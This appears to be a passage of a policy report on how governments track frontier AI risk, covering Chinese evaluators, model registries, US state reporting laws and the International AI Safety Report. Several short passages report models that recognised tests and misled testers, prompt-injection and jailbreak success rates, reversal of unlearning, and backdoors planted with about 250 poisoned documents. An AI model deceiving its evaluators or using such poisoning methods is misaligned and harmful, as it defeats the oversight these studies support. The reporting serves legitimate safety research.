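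The industry ministry issued its warning about six weeks before State Security did, and before agent safety had become a mainstream policy subject. That is quick for any government. But OpenClaw was easy to monitor because it was public software with publicly known flaws, and anyone could examine it without a company's permission. The authorities were also dealing with ordinary security problems. They would not find a model's ability to break into a hardened network in a vulnerability database, so they would have to test for it.

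TC260 followed up with a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 security threats. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. A few of its proposed measures, such as limits on an agent's autonomy, suggest some concern about losing control of agents.

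### Tests at CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

CAICT is the closest thing to an official Chinese tester of AI safety. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and published a much larger version on 10 February 2026. The original tested whether models produced harmful content and how well they withstood attacks. CAICT has since added frontier safety tests, which cover deception, loss of control, a model's self-awareness and its misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance.

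CAICT's testing plans have so far been more ambitious than its published results. In 2025 it released results only on hallucinations (confident false statements) and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark, and that it was unclear when results on frontier risks would follow. CAICT does not name the models in its published results, and neither did AISI in its Trends Report.

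In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed recent models for dangerous capabilities in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It used two thresholds for each area. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while development and release of a model should stop if it crosses the "red line". The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, though some had crossed a yellow line.

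This arrangement helps decision-makers because it links a test result to an action in advance. A minister who hears that a model crossed a red line knows what the testers recommend, without having to ask whether a score of 61% on a biology test is dangerous. The hard part is deciding where to draw the lines. Developers also have no legal duty to stop when a model crosses one.

In February 2026 the laboratory updated its results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The update covered five areas, dropping biological and chemical risks and collusion. The researchers built more complex hacking scenarios and tested whether models could persuade other models. They also studied what happens when agents extend their own memory and tools without supervision, which they call "mis-evolution". Finally, they tested ways to reduce the risks.

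The laboratory's researchers recommend periodic re-evaluation and versioned assessments on their website, AI45Lab. Their own work consists of two large studies several months apart, so readers can learn more from it about particular risks than about the trend. The laboratory also trains models itself, which gives its researchers technical skill but makes it less independent than an organization that only tests them.

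The laboratory's findings can reach government through its director, Zhou Bowen. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made him its chair. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, included agents, the grading of AI applications and safety guardrails, but no tests for dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking.

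### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI started its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 with a report on the third quarter of that year. The platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform is not an instrument of the state, and no law gives Concordia AI access to unreleased models.

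Concordia AI runs the same benchmarks on every model and calculates two scores in each area. The capability score is higher if the model can do more that would help an attacker, and the safety score is higher if it refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks. Concordia AI combines them into a Risk Index, which is highest for a capable model with poor safeguards. It also identifies each model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

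Over the year to the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track only the record high, which can't fall, so the average model could have become less risky over the same period. The indexes for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, peaked early in three of the four areas and then declined. Those for the GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout, while the index for xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.

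The separate benchmarks are easier to interpret than the index. In one year, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of hacking knowledge and from 25 to 40 on a set of practical hacking exercises. Models were therefore much stronger in hacking knowledge than in practical hacking. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols.

Safeguards were often weak. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On another set, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the time. This gap shows how much a safety score depends on the choice of questions. Concordia AI also tested each model against 31 known jailbreaking methods. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

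The figures for loss of control are the hardest to trust. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is reasonable to measure, but a model that lies under pressure in a test is very different from one that escapes human control.

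Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended, found that the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found increases of 17% to 50%, but the larger rise does not by itself show that risk had accelerated, because a new version can bring new tests or a new scale.

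Concordia AI's platform is better than the Shanghai AI Laboratory's studies for tracking trends, since it covers many developers with one method and publishes regularly. The laboratory goes deeper by building its own scenarios and examining self-replication and automated AI research, which standard benchmarks can easily miss. Unlike AISI, neither tests models before their release, and much of Concordia AI's data comes from public benchmarks whose questions may be in the models' training data.

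The two organisations are also not fully independent of each other or of the industry. They jointly wrote the original risk management framework behind the laboratory's tests. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Such collaboration can make developers more careful, and AISI works with companies too, but readers should know about it when Concordia AI ranks the same industry's products. Concordia AI's newsletter is also a leading English-language source on Chinese AI safety policy, so foreign readers often learn about the field from an organisation that wants it to grow.

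### How much influence the Association has

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several of them test models, but the Association itself does not appear to. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Using a network of existing institutes also means the government does not have to choose one as the national champion.

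The Association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its influence depends largely on the people involved. They include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues regard the Association's creation as a victory for experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and they thought a recent speech by Xi might show the group's influence on the leadership. They also recognised that the government may have backed the Association mainly to gain a seat in international talks, while its priority at home remained economic growth.

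Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC exercises its influence through TC260. It adds that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI.

The evidence since then fits parts of both accounts. Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026, and TC260 put Zhou, who heads one of the Association's member institutes, in charge of its AI safety group. But the appointment strengthened TC260, which the sceptics say holds the power, and Zhou could have received it without the Association. A leader's speech is even weaker evidence, because many people advise Xi and most of them would like to take credit for his words. On either account, the Association is a minor source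 of information about frontier models because it collects no test results of its own. Foreign institutes may still value it as a way to reach the Chinese experts who do.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC publishes a list of approved services but not the assessments behind them. Outsiders cannot tell how often it rejects a model, whether its officials ever ask about weapons or hacking, or what they do with the answers. There is also no public record of any tests the Ministry of State Security may have run. If China had a secret programme comparable to the American NSA's, outsiders could not learn of it from China's published documents. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of evaluations by the Association's members is sometimes unclear.

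Some Chinese experts think China does not have the capacity to monitor these risks, so secrecy probably does not explain everything. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, wrote that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models, track their spread and detect hidden backdoors in foreign ones. They called for a permanent assessment centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. Their proposal suggests that no well-known centre of this kind exists, though they may not know what the security services do. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future AI law to require developers to monitor for extreme risks throughout a model's life.

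Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority. By September 2026 the official tone was more anxious. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

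Outsiders cannot calculate a decision lag for any of this. The OpenClaw notices are dated, but they do not show when officials first learned of the problem. For a frontier model, neither date is public. Foreign governments can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's, but these tests do not show what Chinese officials know, and they cannot cover models that Chinese companies have not released.

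## Registries of frontier models and the laws that require developers to file reports

A model registry is a government database in which developers must enter qualifying models and certain facts about them. Officials learn from it that a model exists and who is responsible for it, but registration does not involve testing, so they still have to take the developer's word for what the model can do. China collects some of this information through its filing system for chatbots that companies offer to the public, and the EU does so by requiring developers to notify it of models above a compute threshold.

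### Two proposals for a national registry

In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed that each country register large generative models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would confidentially tell the government a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security Department could run the registry.

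To enforce registration, Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal for companies, individuals and government agencies to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. Customers would then ask for proof of registration, and a developer that refused to register would lose its market. Most developers would probably comply, and officials could look more closely at the rest.

Hadfield also helped to write a much more detailed plan a year later. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would require developers to register a model before giving the public access to it. As an example of where to set the bar, they suggested registering any model that meets one of these conditions:

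- Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data.
- It has at least 10^12 parameters (adjustable numbers) active while it runs.
- Its training used at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has been shown to make work in such a field easier.

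They chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. They would have preferred to use capability tests, but thought the tests of the time were not good enough.

Each entry would name the developer and an emergency contact. It would give the model's size, training compute, type of architecture and hardware, and say whether outsiders could download the model. It would also report the results of the developer's own tests and describe the developer's security standards and how it monitors the model after release. Developers would report the amount and type of training data, but not where it came from. McKernon and colleagues left out the data's source because they expected strong resistance from companies, which might delay the registry.

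Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. Businesses that used a qualifying model without checking that it was registered could be fined, much as American pharmacies face penalties if they don't check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. This would spread the work of enforcement across the market. But customers could not tell whether an unregistered model was below the thresholds or its developer had broken the law, unless the developer had published the relevant figures.

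Both proposals rely on comparisons with other industries. Food producers, drug makers and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens all register with the US government. Under the EU's REACH rules, companies must register any chemical if they make or import more than one tonne of it a year. McKernon and colleagues use these examples to argue that registration is an ordinary first step, and that governments know unusually little about frontier AI given the industry's importance.

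The comparison shows that governments can run such registers, but it is weaker evidence that a register would achieve much by itself, because the existing systems do more than collect filings. The US nuclear regulator also inspects manufacturers, the pathogen programme runs background checks on key staff, and REACH requires special authorisation for the most worrying chemicals. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would require similar filings but no inspections. They left out licences and mandatory safety standards because they thought AI safety testing was too immature to support them.

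McKernon and colleagues would require registration at public release, which is later than in their examples from other industries. American drug makers must register a new drug before clinical trials, and pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing. McKernon and colleagues accept that an AI model could cause harm before release if it escaped control during testing or someone stole it. They still chose release because information about unfinished models is unreliable and because earlier registration would take far more government staff and cooperation from developers. They wanted governments to eventually have information about models still in development.

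### The federal reporting duty

The US government briefly had an earlier reporting system. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence.

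Companies had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These tests covered biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

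The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report each cluster's location and computing power. Such a cluster running at 35% of its maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The reports would therefore have given the government the kind of early warning Whittlestone and Clark wanted.

On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing frontier models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

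Under this schedule, a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. If a company decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run immediately, it would not have to report the run until 15 July, when training was ending. This would rarely happen, because companies have to arrange so much computing power well in advance. The rule would also have covered models a company never released, since a training run was enough to trigger it.

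The information would have been confidential unless the president decided that withholding it was harming national defence. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds. It put the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

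President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the reporting duty, because Congress had never written it into law. The proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out, though it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the rule. The government may have collected only the January 2024 survey under the duty.

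### California, New York and Illinois

State laws now require some of the reports that the federal government no longer requires. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California and New York use the same thresholds to define frontier models and their large developers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained one and has annual revenue above $500 million. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

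California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As enacted in 2025, it also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 has no separate registration requirement.

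New York requires large developers to register. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that registration would begin in November. The state opened its online portal that month, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. They must then file a disclosure statement at least every two years, or when their ownership changes, and pay fees to the state.

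The filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Every quarter, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

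New York's register covers companies, not individual models, so it is narrower than either academic proposal. The office will learn about models mainly from the quarterly summaries and the reports that developers must publish when they release or substantially change a model. It may learn about a dangerous internal model from the summaries, but only if the company's own assessment has identified the danger.

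WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT may pass the quarterly filings to other authorities and must publish an annual report on incidents and model safety. Companies publish their safety frameworks themselves. The public therefore gets more information than the federal rule would have provided, though people outside government may see little of the quarterly filings.

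The attorney general can sue large developers that fail to file a required report or make false statements, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue is a much stronger deterrent. McKernon and colleagues also wanted fines based on revenue, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small team means little to a large company.

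The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It is still unclear how the state would act against a company that did not register, and a spokesperson declined to explain.

New York also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could help the state find problems that developers missed, but the announcement does not say whether it will have access to unreleased models.

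The Paypers describes the Illinois law as similar to California's but with independent audits of companies' compliance. Audits could make the filings much more trustworthy, since California and New York rely mainly on developers' own accounts. But audits need qualified auditors, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal plan from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that there is not yet a healthy market for independent AI auditing.

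### How training runs cross the thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (their utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

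20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25

This run passes the European threshold of 10^25 on its 17th day but finishes at little more than half the American threshold of 10^26. If the company trains for 180 days instead, the run reaches about 1.09 × 10^26, which is only 9% over the American threshold. An estimate of 32% utilisation would put the same run just below it. McKernon and colleagues would accept errors of up to 10% in reported compute, which is enough to make this run appear to fall below the threshold.

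Further training can also take a model over the threshold. Under the RAISE Act, developers must add the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The federal proposal also counted both as training. With the same chips and utilisation, the company could spend about 75 more days on reinforcement learning after the 90-day run before it reached 10^26. It might have a capable model for more than two months before the law treated that model as a frontier model. The National Law Review advises companies to keep a written record of their computing assumptions, which would also help officials check the count.

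Distillation, or training a small model on a large model's output, can keep a capable model below the thresholds. Ten days of training on the same chips would use about 6 × 10^24 operations. The EU also counts the computation used to generate non-public training data, so another week spent generating the data on those chips would bring the total just above 10^25.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final definition, which Mondaq quotes in its account of the March 2026 amendments, includes only the 10^26 threshold. The law now seems not to cover a small model that a company has distilled cheaply from a frontier one.

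Improved algorithms will weaken any fixed compute threshold too. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight to nine months. If that continued, developers in January 2027 could use about 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 in January 2025. The newer model could do as much harm as the older one, though it might no longer be at the frontier. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

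### Objections to registries

Registry entries can quickly become outdated. McKernon and colleagues want developers to check their entries twice a year, and argue that quarterly updates would add work without revealing much more about safety. But if the best models' time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it grows about 1.8-fold in six months. More frequent checks may therefore be worthwhile for a dozen or so large companies.

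McKernon and colleagues propose a better way to handle models that improve between updates. A developer would file a complete new entry if a version exceeded its predecessors by 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. The EU has no such requirement for later versions built from the same pre-training run. Dangerous capabilities would be the hardest of these to measure because, as McKernon and colleagues admitted, there were no reliable tests for them in 2024.

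A central database would also attract spies and criminals. Test results could show them which models were most useful for an attack, and hardware locations could help them plan a theft or sabotage. McKernon and colleagues therefore want a model's architecture described only in general terms, so that a rival could not copy it, and would limit access to approved officials. Leaving out the weights would also prevent a thief from stealing a working model from the registry. These limits make the risk more manageable, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the entries are correct or whether officials use them. An annual public summary, which New York requires and ARI proposes, would help without exposing individual entries.

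Models that companies use only internally are harder to cover, because a ban on using unregistered models works through customers and these models have none. McKernon and colleagues' registry would miss them until release. New York's requirement to file quarterly summaries is an improvement, but it does not apply to laboratories with revenue below $500 million, even well-funded ones. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model and kept it private, it would have to report certain incidents but would file no regular risk assessments.

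ARI's plan deals with this problem more directly. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spend at least $100 million a year on training, whatever their revenue. It also treats internal use as deployment. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report major changes within four business days. Congress would have to pass the plan into law.

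Companies also worry about the burden of reporting. At the federal estimate of 5,000 hours a year, the basic paperwork would probably be minor for firms that can afford frontier training runs, though preparing for outside audits would take longer. McKernon and colleagues warn that the burden could become serious if falling costs brought smaller developers above the thresholds. That risk is a reason to update the thresholds rather than to forgo a registry.

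Duplication is a more immediate concern, because large developers will have to follow rules in three states from January 2027. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments align their forms or accept each other's registrations. Under ARI's plan, a company that met the federal requirements would also satisfy any state rule that was no stricter, but states could still set stricter rules.

Governments also need staff who can understand the filings. McKernon and colleagues argue that officials should run a registry themselves, partly to build this expertise. As a warning against leaving the work to others, they cite Boeing, which was allowed to certify parts of its own designs. Investigators linked some of its aircraft failures to shortcomings in that system. New York has followed this advice by creating an office called DIGIT, but the office made its first full-time hire only in September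 2026. Until more staff arrived, it depended on people from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services.

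## The International AI Safety Report, its interim updates and its publication lag

The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on general-purpose AI for many governments, covering what the technology can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for it in November 2023. Its writers do not test models themselves, so they depend on what others have already studied and made public. Governments learn about particular models from their own tests and from the reports that developers file.

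### How the report is made

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, has chaired the report from the start and has ultimate responsibility for it. For the 2026 edition he led more than 30 writers, including the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The UK government commissioned the series and AISI hosts its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Staff at Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio advises, share the secretariat's work, which is operational. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

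Governments take part through an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has one nominee each from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The report's publicity gives the total as "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which includes the three organisations. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the text, so no government can veto any of it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

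The review has two rounds. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then send a combined draft to the panel, to senior advisers, and to companies and civil-society organisations. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 draft, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI is not on the list, and neither is any major Chinese developer, although Zhipu (now Z.AI) reviewed the first report. Companies can correct mistakes about their own models, but they also have an interest in how the models look to governments. The main protection against this is that the writers decide which comments to accept.

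The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. Its writers can report that attackers often get past a certain safeguard, but they leave governments to decide whether to require a better one. This probably makes it easier for China and the EU to support the same document, since governments disagree much more about regulation than about test scores. It also means that officials have to work out for themselves how to respond to an alarming result. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines, by contrast, show what the testers recommend. Bengio keeps his own opinions separate from the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, he said that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, but he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair.

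### The American withdrawal

The United States is the only country that had a nominee on the panel for the first report and none for the second. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department served on it for the interim report and the first full report. When the second report came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

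The United States' reasons are unclear. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, regardless of what it thought of the text. It is also unclear when it left the panel. The report's team still counted 30 countries on the panel in November 2025, which suggests that the United States left in the following ten weeks, unless the count was already out of date.

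The US withdrawal probably had little effect on the report's content, because American universities supplied many of the writers and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. Backing the report also commits a government to very little, since the report does not claim to represent its backers' views. But the United States is home to most of the leading developers, and its government has now declined to back a report that covers their models and that China's nominee helped review.

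### The editions so far

Bengio's team produced the interim report in six months, in time for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It had 75 contributors and a separate section on the experts' differing views. The first full report followed in January 2025, with 96 contributors, shortly before the Paris summit. The second had more than 100 contributors and 220 pages, and came out in the same month as India's summit. The full editions therefore follow the summit schedule, which is unrelated to when developers release important models.

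The second report covers fewer subjects than the first. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They wanted to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). They also added forecasts, and scenarios for 2030, to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes.

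Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and government-linked hackers were already using AI, but it was uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment, though demand for early-career workers had fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

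Between the two full reports, the team published a First Key Update on 15 October 2025 and a Second Key Update on 25 November. No further Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Both 2025 updates were out by the same point in the previous cycle.

### What the Key Updates added

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the foreword to the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too fast for "a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months, or sometimes weeks. The Key Updates are short reports on the areas that have changed most.

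The first update, on capabilities, described how developers had begun to reward models for correct answers, which taught the models to work through problems in steps, and to let them use more computing power while doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects, models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best could answer about 26%. The 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year.

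Bengio and colleagues also gave reasons to discount these results. Up to 35% of the text in some models' answers on SWE-bench Verified matched the benchmark, a sign that the models had memorised it in training. In one study, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. On a coding test designed to prevent memorisation, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. In a few laboratory studies, some models had also recognised that they were being tested and misled the people running the test.

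The second update was about safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that prompt injection, in which an attacker uses a specially written input to get round a model's safeguards, was succeeding less often than before. But skilled attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each attempt were independent, only about 7% of attempts would succeed, so a safeguard that stops about 93% of attacks can still be beaten by someone who automates them.

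Other findings in the second update mattered more for open-weight models. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers had reversed this by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the dangerous material before training seemed to work better. Attackers could also plant a hidden weakness in a model by adding as few as 250 documents to its training data, and attacking larger models did not seem to take many more. The number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. A published framework is a statement of intent, so this count is weak evidence of how safely companies work.

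### How old the evidence is

| Edition | Published | Latest evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Unclear | About six months at most |
| First report | January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | Under two months |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | August 2025 or later | Eleven weeks at most |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Mid-October 2025 or later | Six weeks at most |
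| Second report | 3 February 2026 | End of November 2025 | Nine weeks |

The dates for the two full reports are their evidence cut-offs. The dates for the Key Updates are inferred from their contents, because the first includes a result from August 2025 and the second cites the first. The interim report's gap cannot have been much longer than six months, because nobody had commissioned the report before then.

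Nine weeks between writing and publication is short for a document with more than 100 contributors, but important models appeared in that time. Two weeks after the writers finished the first report, OpenAI announced early results for o3, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note about both before publication. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. R1 showed that researchers were making this kind of model cheaper to run. Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote the risk assessments.

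The first report opened with a frank note about developments after its cut-off. The second report has no such note, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the December after its cut-off.

The table understates the age of the evidence, because researchers take time to do and publish the studies the reports cite. Faster drafting would not remove this delay. The Second Key Update's chart of prompt-injection attacks, for example, ends with models released in July 2025, four months before publication. The First Key Update cites an estimate of how much Python code AI was writing in 2024.

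### How quickly the findings go out of date

As with a late decision, evidence that is L months old understates a quantity that doubles every D months by a factor of 2^(L/D). The most obvious such quantity is the time horizon, which the First Key Update put at more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. A rise to exactly two hours would be growth of about 6.7 times, or one doubling every 4.4 months, so four months is a reasonable value for D.

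When the second report came out, its evidence was about two months old and the factor was only 1.4. By the end of August 2026, the evidence was nine months old and the factor was about 4.8. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard still presented the findings as current in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article that was online by mid-September. By this measure, its readers were learning about models with about a fifth of the current time horizon.

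Most of this staleness comes from the time between editions. With a yearly report and a two-month gap, the evidence is two months old at publication and 14 months old just before the next edition, when the factor is about 11. If the team cut the gap to one month, the evidence would reach 13 months old and the factor would still exceed nine. If it kept the two-month gap but published every three months, the evidence would be at most five months old and the factor would peak at 2.4. Publishing more often would therefore keep the report much more current while allowing a fairly careful review.

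The Key Updates could have had this effect, but they were poorly timed. The team published nothing for more than eight months after the first report, then released both updates and the second report within 16 weeks.

The formula holds only for quantities that double at a steady rate. Applied to the 26% score on Humanity's Last Exam, it would give an impossible score of about 125% nine months later. It also does not apply to the labour-market findings, which may change slowly or suddenly. Even for the time horizon, the formula assumes that the trend continued after the cut-off, which a reader cannot tell from an old report.

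### The February report and the events of 2026

Many of the report's statements about the future are too broad to check. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

The report cited a study that found the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. If this continued, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*. At a success rate of 50%, models had already passed two hours in 2025. The projection may assume a higher rate, since the report's own figure for reliable work was half an hour. Ten months of growth from half an hour would give about 80 minutes by the end of September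 2026 if the length doubles every seven months, and nearly two and a half hours if it doubles every 4.4 months.

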